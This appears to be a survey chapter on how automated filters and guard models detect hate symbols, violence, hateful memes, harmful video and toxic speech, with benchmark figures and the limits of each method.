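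As with text, a more detailed policy improves the classification of images. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, to classify images as safe or unsafe without defining harm, its F1 score was 61%. Prompts that included definitions of the harm categories raised the score to 68% and 71%. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which made it impractical for large collections. Small guard models are much cheaper to run.

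Guard models can still miss small details. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* (2026), the guard model's encoder takes square images of 896 by 896 pixels. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink to less than a quarter of its width, so a badge 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 13 pixels.

### One symbol in four settings

The swastika shows how the techniques differ. The Nazis made it their emblem, but it is also an ancient religious symbol that appears on many Hindu temples. The table gives each technique's likely result, inferred from how the technique works.

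| Picture | Hash matching | Encoder with classifier | Symbol detector | Guard model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at a rally | Match only if this photo is in the bank | High hate score | Swastika | Violation |
| Page of a history textbook | Match only if the page reprints a photo in the bank | Uncertain, because most of the page is text | Swastika | Allowed, if the policy exempts education |
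| Hindu temple | No match | Depends on whether the training data included temples | Swastika, or nothing if trained only on Nazi versions | Allowed |
| Crossed out on a protest sign | No match | High hate score | Swastika | Allowed, if the model notices the line through it |

The detector's output is nearly the same for every row, although only the first picture is likely to break a rule. The rest of the picture is usually enough to judge the temple and the protest sign, but judging the textbook page may require its caption or the surrounding text.

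A photograph of a hate group's rally is the hardest case, because a supporter, a journalist and a historian could all post the same image. To tell them apart, the filter would need the caption and perhaps the account's other posts. Meta's policy allows users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn hateful groups, but the company removes a post if the user's intent is unclear.

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) shows how people use such context. The Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, considered two Instagram posts with the Odal rune, a letter from an old alphabet that the Nazis adopted as a symbol. One had the rune in the caption to photographs of a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt printed with an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The other showed drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword,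 with a neutral account of its early history and an offer to sell prints. The Board agreed with Meta that the first post broke the rules and the second did not, whereas a filter that removed every Odal rune would have removed both.

A third post was ambiguous even in context. It showed a woman in a face covering with the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans, and its caption expressed pride in being Slavic. A majority of the Board thought the post glorified white nationalism, but a minority said Slavic pride does not automatically imply that ideology. Whether a filter classified this post correctly would depend on which side's judgment was used as the label.

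Meta sorts symbols by how people normally use them. A very short list contains notorious symbols that moderators working at scale always treat as violations. A much longer list, which includes the kolovrat, contains symbols that mostly refer to hateful groups. Meta removes these too, unless they appear in an allowed context such as political discussion. Another short list, which includes the Odal rune, contains symbols with common harmless uses, and specialists assess these individually.

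The Board worried that Meta was removing too much harmless content and found that the company did not collect detailed enough data to tell whether it was. The Board recommended an automatic alert for sudden spikes in wrongful removals of symbols, similar to one Meta created after the Colombian cartoon case.

### Number codes and altered symbols

Some hate symbols are ordinary numbers, such as 1488, which white supremacists use as a code. The 14 refers to a fourteen-word slogan, and 88 stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Text recognition would transcribe the number from a white supremacist banner, but also from a museum label for a painting made in 1488. ADL searched for the code in text on Steam, a platform for buying and discussing video games, and found 60,721 uses. To avoid false alarms, it ignored 1488 when it was part of a longer number.

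Some hate symbols are posted as text, which image filters do not examine. Steam users can't put images in comments, so some post swastikas made of letters and punctuation marks. HateVision can't scan these because they aren't image files, and word lists miss them because they contain no banned words. ADL instead compared the comments with 177 known drawings of extremist symbols, allowing for small differences as a perceptual hash does for pictures. It found 1.18 million potentially extremist pieces of copied text, including written messages, and about half were versions of the swastika. This search shares hash matching's main weakness, because it can't find a drawing that differs substantially from all the known ones.

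### How reliably do filters recognise hate symbols?

The *SoUnD Framework* (2023), a guide to analysing who appears in AI training data and how, rated automatic detection of sexual imagery as low effort. It listed automatic detection of hateful symbols in images as not possible at the time.

HateVision shows that a specialised detector can recognise a fixed set of symbols well. ADL ran it on about 152 million Steam profile pictures, and it flagged 493,954. Staff checked 1,100 of the flagged pictures and found that 1,081 contained the symbol. This implies roughly 8,500 false alarms in the whole collection, or about one in every 18,000 pictures.

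That precision measures how often HateVision identifies a symbol correctly, not how often the picture is hateful. More than half of the detections were of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that extremists often use but that ADL acknowledges is not by itself a sign of extremism. HateVision also can't take context into account, so ADL left out the Star of David, which is usually harmless but can be part of an antisemitic image. It doesn't recognise faces either, so it misses portraits of mass murderers that users display as a tribute.

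UnsafeBench tested filters on the broader task of judging whether an image is hateful. Qu and colleagues collected real images from a large web dataset and AI-generated ones from an online gallery, using search terms for eleven harm categories. Three of the researchers labelled the images, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

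Q16 had the highest F1 score on hateful images, at 53%, while GPT-4V scored 42%. On sexual images, GPT-4V scored 85%. Both filters missed 58 of the hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos.

Both filters recognised hateful images better than their low F1 scores suggest. In the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and flagged 17% of safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% of hateful images but flagged 43% of safe ones, so its main problem was false alarms. These rates and the F1 scores imply that only about 16% of the images in the category were hateful. If half had been, both filters would have had an F1 of about 75%.

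General-purpose models have improved greatly since GPT-4V, but extremist material was still a weak point in 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) found that six models tended to struggle most with extremist content in more than 25,000 chats, some of which involved interpreting images. This is only indirect evidence about hate symbols, because the test measured how well the models identified and countered harmful ideas across several formats.

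### Violence in news, film, games and surgery

Blood, wounds and weapons are visual clues to violence, but violence has no fixed shape the way a swastika does. On UnsafeBench, GPT-4V had an F1 of 74% for violence and Q16 had 65%. Both did better on a separate category of shocking images, where GPT-4V had 84% and Q16 had 78%.

Visual clues can lead a filter to flag harmless images and miss harmful ones. A photograph of an operation shows blood and an open body, so an encoder-based classifier may well give it a high score. A guard model has a better chance of recognising the surgical instruments and applying an exception for medicine. A threatening image may show no violence, such as a picture of a handgun beside a piece of paper with a name on it. A detector can find the gun and text recognition can transcribe the name, but the filter also has to determine whether the name is the recipient's.

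A still from a realistic war film can look like a news photograph of a real killing. A policy may allow the film still but put the news photograph behind a warning, so the filter needs information about the image's source. Game scenes are often easier to identify because they look computer-generated, but a classifier trained on photographs may miss the violence in them. Qu and colleagues found fight scenes in an artistic style among the AI-generated images that Q16 and GPT-4V wrongly classified as safe.

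### Do filters work on AI-generated images?

Most of the older filters in UnsafeBench learned from real photographs. The table shows their F1 on sexual images from each source.

| Filter | Images used for training | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 78% | 68% |
| NudeNet | Real | 65% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | Unknown | 83% | 73% |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 69% | 82% |
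| GPT-4V | Unknown | 87% | 83% |

The two filters known to have been trained on real images did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, did worse on real ones. This suggests that filters have trouble with any kind of image missing from their training data, not just AI-generated ones. Nudity filters also tend to make more errors on some women's bodies and skin tones, which these overall scores don't show.

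The gap was larger for hateful images. Q16's F1 fell from 64% on real images to 34% on AI-generated ones, and GPT-4V's fell from 56% to 25%. But MultiHeaded's F1 also fell, from 32% to 23%, even though it was trained only on AI-generated images. The AI-generated set may have contained a lower share of hateful images, which may explain part of the drop.

Qu and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment by altering copies of the same pictures. They took real sexual or violent images that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly and had an image generator repaint them as oil paintings, at six strengths. They also rearranged the images into grids of smaller pictures, a common layout in AI image galleries. After they removed variations whose content had changed in editing, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the painting effect became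 stronger and the grids became finer. With so few originals, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the comparison shows that a change in style or layout alone can make a filter misclassify an image.

Developers can reduce the gap by training on generated images. Wang and colleagues searched for training data in a pool that included 26.8 million such images from seven generators.

### Why guards built for conversations do worse on images alone

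Wang and colleagues also tested recent guard models, both on images alone and on images with a user's request. The image-only tests were HarmImageTest (a combination of public image-safety datasets), LlavaGuard's test set, and 1,000 images from the team's SafeAtlas-Bench. The last column of the table averages results from BeaverTails-V, SPA-VL and VLGuard, which included requests. All figures are F1 scores.

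| Guard model | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard test set | SafeAtlas-Bench images | Images with requests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26% | 18% | 26% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 50% | 43% | 27% | 83% |
| LlavaGuard | 66% | 76% | 50% | 54% |
| SafeAtlas Guard (8 billion parameters) | 68% | 72% | 74% | 88% |

Half of the SafeAtlas-Bench images count as unsafe. Given that share, the low F1 scores of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 mean that each model missed at least two thirds of the unsafe images, whatever its false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 Vision detected essentially none of them.

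The tests may differ in their share of unsafe items, so comparing models within a column is more informative than comparing scores across columns. Nemotron leads LlavaGuard by 29 points when images come with a request, but LlavaGuard leads by 16 to 33 points on images alone. Different shares of unsafe items could not reverse the order like this.

The most likely reason is that the models were trained for different tasks. NVIDIA designed Nemotron 3.5 to judge a written prompt, optionally accompanied by an image. Its example pairs a photograph with the question "How can I steal money from here?", which shows harmful intent even if the photograph is harmless. A model trained on many examples like this learns to look for a harmful request, and a picture of a swastika flag by itself contains no request. LlavaGuard learned to judge images, which would explain why it does relatively poorly when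 the harm is in the text.

Gaps in the training data may add to the problem. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip very graphic images to protect them from distress, so the model probably learned from few human-labelled examples of extreme gore. This weakness is also hard to judge from NVIDIA's published tests. They include image benchmarks, but VLGuard, for example, pairs each image with a request instead of testing the image alone. NVIDIA also measured false positives on three sets of ordinary images with questions, which it assumed were all safe. The rates were 0.1% for AI2D, 2.3% for MMMU and 5.8% for DocVQA, but a model that overlooks dangerous images could achieve the same rates. All these figures are identical to those published for the previous version, Nemotron 3, so they may not come from tests of the newer model.

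SafeAtlas Guard's results suggest that one model can learn to judge images alone as well as requests and responses. Its training data included 228,727 judgements of images alone, along with judgements of the other two, and its instructions specify which to judge. However, some of its lead may come from the test procedure. Wang and colleagues used validation data to set its threshold separately for each benchmark, while the other models used their normal decision rules. The labels for the SafeAtlas-Bench images also came from the same process as SafeAtlas Guard's training data. That process discarded any image on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o disagreed, so the test probably leaves out many of the most difficult images.

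The comparison does not include Google's ShieldGemma 2, another guard model that can assess images. Its scores also combine all types of harm, so they can't show whether recent guard models are still worse at detecting hate symbols than nudity. An operator screening uploaded images would have to test this on labelled images of each kind, without an accompanying request.

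## What happens when the harm lies in a combination of text, image, sound or video?

A post can be insulting even when each of its parts is harmless. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" printed over a photograph of a skunk. The sentence alone is a compliment and the photograph alone just shows an animal, so a text filter would correctly pass the first and an image filter would correctly pass the second.

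Some combinations point to harms more serious than an insult. In the OmniGuard paper, Zhu and colleagues pair the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop, which suggests a risk of suicide. They also pair a video of police on patrol with a question about overcoming obstacles, which suggests the user is planning a crime.

### Why combining separate scores fails

Averaging the scores of the text filter and the image filter does not solve this problem. A second example from Kiela and colleagues helps show why. It puts the sentence "look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed. Pairing each sentence from the two examples with each picture gives four possible memes.

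| | Skunk | Tumbleweed |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | Mean | Odd but harmless |
| "Look how many people love you" | Odd but harmless | Mean |

Suppose the text filter gives the first sentence 0.2 and the second 0.1, and the image filter gives the skunk 0.3 and the tumbleweed 0.2. The two mean memes then average 0.25 and 0.15, so the threshold has to be 0.15 or lower to catch both. But the filter would then also flag the first sentence over the tumbleweed, which averages 0.20.

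Better scores for the text and images would not help. One of the two sentences must score at least as high as the other. Putting that sentence in the other meme makes the meme harmless but cannot lower its average score, so any threshold that catches both mean memes also flags a harmless one. The same problem arises if the filter takes the higher of the text and image scores, multiplies them, or uses any other rule in which a higher score for one part never lowers the total.

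A joint model avoids the problem by processing the words and the picture together before it produces a score. Vision-language guard models, for example, process vectors for regions of the picture alongside vectors for the words, so they can represent "smell" differently when a region contains a skunk. Researchers call this early fusion. In late fusion, a system scores the words and the picture separately and then combines the scores.

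### The Hateful Memes challenge

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook designed a meme dataset so that a model could not do well by judging the text or the image alone. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed them down to about 46,000 candidate memes. They removed memes with slurs, because a text filter could catch those by itself. Annotators then rebuilt memes with licensed stock photographs and rated how hateful the results were.

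The annotators looked for a small change to the picture or text that would make each hateful meme harmless. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a pair of memes that use the word "blast". One is racist because the word appears over a photograph of a man in traditional dress and suggests an explosion, while the other has the same text over a photograph of friends dancing at a party and is harmless.

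The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. In its test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the text and image are combined, 10% are hateful because of the text or the image alone, 40% are the harmless variants, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. The table gives results from the paper's revised version. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

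| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7% | 0.54 |
| Text only | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| Average of the text and image scores | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| Best joint model | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% | not measured |

Averaging the scores improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over text alone, less than the variation between training runs. The joint model did better but was still 15 points behind people. Those people were annotators with four hours of training, and they disagreed with the final label on about one meme in seven, which suggests that some labels are debatable.

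More than 3,000 people entered a public competition on the dataset in 2020. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the top five entries reached 70–75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 on a new set of memes.

These scores are a poor guide to how many hateful memes get past the filters on a real platform, because half of the test memes are hateful and most of the harmless ones were deliberately made to resemble hateful ones. The dataset is better suited to comparing methods. For example, *GatedCLIP* (2026) compares two ways of combining the vectors that CLIP produces for a meme's text and image. Averaging the vectors gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while a trained network reached 0.66.

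### Meme detection in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models come close to the human score. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model and raised its accuracy on Hateful Memes from 63.4% to 83.5%, 1.2 percentage points below that of human annotators.

Many memes depend on knowledge of a person, an event or a symbol, so the team began with background knowledge and trained the model in three stages:

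1. For each training meme, one AI agent wrote search queries for Wikipedia. Another used the results to explain what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and what they mean together. Learning to write such explanations raised the model's accuracy to 74.7%.
2. The model then learned to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a meme was hateful, which raised accuracy to 81.9%.
3. Finally, it practised on the training memes about which it was least confident, which brought accuracy to 83.5%.

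The order of these stages matters. When the team trained the same model to write an explanation and then a verdict together, its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 75.6% for a version trained only on the labels. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning before a verdict does not reliably improve it. The explanations were still useful in a separate training stage.

The 83.5% probably overstates how well the model would do on new memes, because researchers have been refining their methods on this dataset for six years. Other meme datasets also have faults. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that Harm-P, a collection of memes about American politics, contains many duplicates across its training and test data. A model can classify these correctly by remembering them.

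Harm that depends on a small detail is still difficult to detect. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, collected 9,895 memes in which a single word, gesture or object determines the meaning. Their classifier matches each word with the parts of the picture it relates to and leaves irrelevant parts unmatched. Its F1 score was 88% for harmful memes but only 77% for hateful ones.

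### How well do guard models handle combinations?

Omni-UBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests the problem beyond memes. It has 183,977 samples from 37 datasets, covering text, images, audio, video and mixtures of them. The team ran 15 models, of which seven were general-purpose and eight were dedicated guards, and scored them on three dimensions:

- Safety is how well a model detects unsafe content.
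- Utility is how often it lets ordinary questions through.
- Reliability is how well it avoids flagging inputs that are blank or merely worded suspiciously.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a very low score on one dimension greatly lowers it. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored 80 out of 100 for safety but only 32 overall, because it also flagged most harmless content.

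The models' average recall was 39% on 150 pairs of a sentence and an image that are harmless separately but unsafe together. On content in a single modality, it was 86% for text, 89% for images, 90% for audio and 42% for video. The single-modality figures come from a different collection, so the comparison is approximate, but recall on the pairs was far lower than on text, images or audio.

Recall can be high even when a sample combines several modalities. It averaged 89% for text, image and audio together, and 93% for text, video and audio. In those samples, at least one part probably reveals the harm on its own, so a model can detect it without working out how the parts relate.

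Recall alone can also make a model that flags nearly everything look better than it is, so the table shows each model's recall on the 150 pairs alongside its false positive rates on three kinds of harmless input.

| Model | Recall on pairs harmful only together | Ordinary questions about pictures | Same pictures, suspicious wording | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 58% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
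| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 71% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (general) | 37% | 12% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, retrained as a guard | 49% | 0% | 47% | 49% |
| OmniGuard-7B (guard) | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (guard) | 73% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 69% | 93% | 79% | 99% |

GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the highest recall. Gemini's recall is almost as high, and it raises a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary picture questions. OmniGuard raises few false alarms but misses 92% of the pairs, even though its developers used this kind of danger to explain why they built it. With only 150 pairs, each model's recall is uncertain by up to about eight percentage points, which is too little to explain OmniGuard's low recall.

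### Flagging blank images and harmless questions

For the blank-input test, Wang and colleagues took samples from seven datasets and replaced text with a repeated placeholder word, images with a white rectangle of the same size, audio with silence of the same duration, and video with a blank clip. The replaced part contained nothing harmful, so a model that still answered "unsafe" was not basing its verdict on harmful content in that part.

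Several models did this often. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all of the silent clips. MultiGuard, a dedicated guard that the team rebuilt for the test, flagged 84% of the silent clips and 79% of the blank images. It had passed every ordinary question about a picture, so a test with only normal pictures would have missed the fault.

Training a model as a guard sometimes caused it to flag the silent clips. MiniCPM-o-4.5, another general-purpose model, flagged none of them before the team trained it on safety examples and 96% afterwards. About 46% of the training examples with audio were unsafe, so the model may have learned to treat certain combinations of format and wording as warning signs.

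For the test of suspicious wording, the team took harmless pictures and replaced the original questions with wording that often accompanies dangerous images, such as a request for the best way to carry out the activity shown. With a picture of someone baking, that is just a request for a recipe. MiMo-V2.5's false positive rate still rose from 1% to 25%, and Gemini's from 2% to 37%. Across all 15 models, the rate averaged 46% for pictures and 29% for audio. For video, it averaged 39% across the 13 models that took that test.

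These false alarms could be a nuisance in ordinary use, because people often ask how to do or make what they see in a photograph. A model that relies on such phrases can also miss dangerous combinations that don't contain them, like the rooftop picture with "I want to fly".

### Why video is harder

Video filters usually examine a sample of frames, because processing every frame takes too much computation. If a filter samples 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are 37.5 seconds apart, and a three-second violent act has about an 8% chance of appearing in any of them. In a 30-second clip, 16 frames would be less than two seconds apart, so at least one would always show the act.

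Taking more frames creates another problem if an image filter judges each one separately and flags the video when any frame looks unsafe. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it flags about 15% of harmless videos at 16 frames each and nearly all of them at 600. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, but the filter is still more likely to wrongly flag a long video.

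Some harm in video isn't visible in any single frame. Zhu, Liu and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step tutorial on building a dangerous device, where each frame may show only hands and ordinary parts. The order of events can matter too. One frame of a man standing and another of him on the ground could come from a video of somebody knocking him down or helping him up. Frames also leave out the soundtrack, and a transcript restores the words but not the tone of voice or background noise.

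The average recall of 42% on video in Omni-UBench overstates how well the models detect harmful videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard had the highest recall, at 100% and 98%, but they also flagged about half of the blank videos. Without these two models, the average is 31%. MiMo-V2.5 was the best of the others at 65%, while OmniGuard-7B caught 26% and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8%.

### What OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni try

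Both guards are built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a family of general-purpose models that accept text, images, audio and video. The guards' developers trained them to explain their verdicts, hoping this would teach them how the parts of an input relate.

For OmniGuard, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 210,000 labelled samples and had larger models write an explanation for each label. Training on the explanations as well as the labels, rather than the labels alone, raised average F1 from 79.8% to 81.4% on video and from 63.7% to 65.8% on audio. Results also improved on three tests of mixed content, but those tests contained only unsafe items, so the improvement could simply mean that OmniGuard had become more likely to flag any content, safe or unsafe.

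The team also trained versions of the guard that each left out one modality. The version trained without video had an F1 of 76.6% on video, compared with 78.9% for versions trained with it. Much of what a guard learns from other modalities therefore seems to carry over to video. The main drawback is the delay while the model writes its explanation.

GuardReasoner-Omni writes its reasoning before its verdict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues first trained it on 181,000 samples with reasoning written by larger models. They then had it answer the same training questions several times, kept those it got right only some of the time, and trained it further on these with a reward:

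reward = accuracy − length penalty

The accuracy score gives 0.5 for a correct verdict on the user's request and 0.5 for a correct verdict on the assistant's response. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are correct and the output exceeds a target length, so the model learns to be brief about cases it can solve without being penalized for reasoning at length about cases it gets wrong. For the larger version, the penalty cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177 without reducing accuracy on requests.

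In the developers' own tests, the larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 95.9% on XD-Violence, a collection of violent videos. An earlier guard from the same line of work, which judged 16 frames of each video separately, had an F1 of 86.3%. However, GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on videos from XD-Violence, so the gain may come as much from training on similar videos as from better analysis of events over time. On FVC, a video dataset it was not trained on, its F1 was 69.1%.

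The 8% recall in Omni-UBench also suggests poor performance on unfamiliar video. That test is quite different, though, because its videos convey harmful requests, whereas XD-Violence shows violent acts. A guard that has learned to recognise fights and explosions may find few of those cues in Omni-UBench.

### Do general-purpose models now do as well as dedicated guards?

The largest general-purpose models score highest on Omni-UBench. MiMo-V2.5 leads with an overall score of 91.9, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.6 and OmniGuard-7B at 86.0. These scores include some safety tests not described here. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lightweight model from 2025, so the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 would probably do better. Even the top models disagreed with the labels much more often on sensitive topics such as ethics and politics, where the rules are often unclear.

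Size explains part of this lead, since MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters and the two dedicated guards have at most seven billion. Comparing a model with its own retrained version is fairer. When Wang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, its score for detecting ordinary unsafe content rose from 79 to 85, but its reliability fell by 12 points. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, detection rose by 17 points and reliability fell by 31. By contrast, OmniGuard made far fewer false alarms than the model it was trained from, but its recall on pairs that are harmful only in combination fell from 29% to 8%.

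The GuardReasoner-Omni paper reports more favourable results for dedicated guards. The larger version averaged an F1 of 86.4% on 24 benchmarks of user requests, compared with 62.8% for Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general-purpose model. But Qwen's average includes a score of 0% on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage. Qwen can recognise some harmful video, since it had an F1 of 85% on the unsafe videos of SafeWatch in Omni-UBench. It probably scored 0% on UCF-Crime because its instructions did not make clear that footage of a crime counted as a harmful request.

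Training has a clearer advantage on a narrow task with good labelled examples. On Hateful Memes, the model that Xu and colleagues trained beat an untrained system built on a model ten times its size, by 83.5% to 75.8%. Sharma and Patil's trained classifier also outperformed the vision-language models they compared it with on three meme datasets. An operator with many labelled memes would therefore probably do best to train a small model on them. For mixed content without such examples, a large general-purpose model is the better choice if the operator can afford to run it on every item, or at least on the items that a cheaper filter flags as uncertain. However, a cheap filter that scores text and images separately will not flag the skunk meme, so the large model would never check it.

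## How is abuse detected in speech and other sound?

Tone of voice can change the meaning of words, much as a picture can. "I know where you live" is a threat in a menacing voice, but an ordinary remark from a friend offering a lift home. Operators can filter speech by transcribing it and filtering the text, or by classifying the sound itself.

### The two designs step by step

A transcript filter works like this:

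1. Software cuts the audio into short clips and often drops the silent ones.
2. A speech recognition model writes down the words in each clip.
3. A text filter scores the transcript and flags the clip if the score reaches the threshold.

Transcribing speech lets the operator reuse an existing text filter and lets reviewers read the transcript. But it discards paralinguistic cues (what a voice conveys besides the words, such as tone, emotion and pace), so "I know where you live" produces the same transcript in any tone of voice. Transcription also usually discards screams, gunshots and other sounds that aren't speech.

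A direct audio filter replaces the last two steps with an audio encoder and a small classifier. The encoder, already trained on a large amount of speech, turns the clip into vectors, and the classifier scores them for each category of harm. The vectors can represent tone as well as words, but labelled recordings for training the classifier are scarce. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) presents a compromise in which the classifier learns from speech and transcripts together but needs only the audio in use.

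### An invented example of what transcription loses

Suppose, using invented figures, that a voice chat service has 1,000 harmful clips, 800 of them harmful in their words and 200 only in their tone. Speech recognition preserves the harmful words in its transcripts of 85% of the 800 clips, and the text filter catches 90% of those.

| Stage | Clips remaining | Clips lost |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful clips | 1,000 | – |
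| Harmful in their words | 800 | 200 |
| Harmful words still in the transcript | 680 | 120 |
| Flagged by the text filter | 612 | 68 |

Recall is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 61%, even though the text filter catches 90% of the transcripts that contain harmful words. A perfect text filter would raise recall only to 68%, and perfect transcription with the original filter would raise it to 72%. Even if both were perfect, recall would be 80%, because the other 200 clips have harmless transcripts.

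A direct filter running alongside could catch some of those 200 clips. If it caught half of them and nothing else, recall would rise to about 71%. However, it would also add false alarms.

### Delay, cost and noise

A transcript filter runs its two models one after the other, so their delays add up. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) runs a transcript filter and a direct audio classifier at the same time. It took 1.4 seconds per clip on a single graphics processor. Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds to judge the audio by itself, but that includes sending the clip over the internet, so the comparison favours AudioGuard.

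If a filter takes even 1.4 seconds to detect an abusive remark, other people in a live chat have already heard it. Holding back everyone's speech until a filter had checked it would make conversation awkward. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, therefore acts after the remark has been heard. According to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), it warns offenders first and takes stronger measures if they continue.

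Direct classifiers can be small and therefore cheap to run. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) describes an internal system with 320 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the original Llama Guard, that handles 10,000 requests per second at peak. Modulate, an American company that sells the voice moderation system ToxMod to game studios, saves money by analysing only some conversations. In *Meta's Preferred Voice Moderation Solution*, the company explains that a first stage removes silence and background noise and selects the conversations most likely to need attention.

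Background noise makes both designs less accurate. When Kang and colleagues added noise to their test clips, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. Speech recognition also makes mistakes on clean audio, especially with some accents, and occasionally adds words that nobody spoke. To prepare its text filter for such mistakes, the team trained it on imperfect transcripts, which a speech recognition model produced from texts read aloud by a synthetic voice. This raised the filter's average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%.

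The noise test is weak evidence of how well these systems handle people talking over each other. When voices overlap, speech recognition may drop one speaker's words or join two people's sentences, while a direct classifier may detect abuse without identifying who said it. A game can avoid much of this problem if it receives each player's microphone audio as a separate stream.

### Filtering many languages

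Speech recognition is much better in some languages than in others. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, gives this as a reason to classify sound directly. The classifier it describes, MuTox, turns a clip into a single vector and passes it through three small layers to get a score.

Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) released *MuTox*, the first dataset of toxic speech to cover as many as 30 languages. The MuTox classifier did about as well as trained text filters and had, on average, twice the F1 score of a word list filter that covers a similar number of languages.

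A transcript filter also needs its text filter to work in each language. Kang and colleagues trained theirs on English alone and tested it in 17 languages. Its F1 was 86% in English, 69% in French and 56% in Hindi. Training improved the score in every language but most in English, which widened the gap between English and the others. The test clips in other languages were machine translations read by synthetic voices, and real speakers may be harder to understand.

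### Can a classifier learn to recognise a toxic tone?

*DeToxy* (2021) introduced an early dataset for classifying toxic speech and argued that transcription can lose tone and emotion. But Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Content* that the labels in DeToxy's public version depend only on the words. A classifier could therefore score perfectly on it while ignoring tone.

Ba and colleagues built ToxiAlert-Bench to fill this gap. It contains 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours of audio, with labels for where the toxicity comes from. Two experts labelled every clip, and their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The table combines the paper's counts.

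| Source of toxicity | Real recordings | Synthetic speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 | 0 | 6,953 |
| Tone only | 320 | 6,408 | 6,728 |
| Words and tone | 2,551 | 0 | 2,551 |
| None (safe) | 9,921 | 6,408 | 16,329 |

About 95% of the tone-only clips are synthetic. To make them, the team had GPT-4o write sentences with harmless wording and a speech generator read them in character voices chosen to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual. The team added an equal number of safe synthetic clips so that a classifier could not treat every artificial voice as toxic, though it could still learn to recognise the character voices.

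Among toxic clips from real recordings, only 3% were toxic through tone alone. At that share, the hypothetical transcript filter above would have 74% recall instead of 61%. These clips came from existing research collections, including audiobooks, so the share could be quite different in voice chat.

The team's classifier, ToxiAlert, has an encoder and two heads, which are small networks that use the same vectors for different tasks. The source head gives one score for toxic words and another for toxic tone, and both can be high. The category head chooses between "safe" and seven types of toxicity. The team trained the source head first, then the category head, and finally both together to minimise

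total loss = 0.2 × source loss + 0.8 × category loss

where each loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Removing the source head lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 75.0%, so learning where the toxicity came from seems to help the model identify its type.

| Model | Accuracy, eight categories | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, toxic or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 80.0% | 69.7% | 86.3% |
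| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 57.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 61.9% | 39.9% | 64.5% |
| DeToxy's classifier | – | – | 85.7% |

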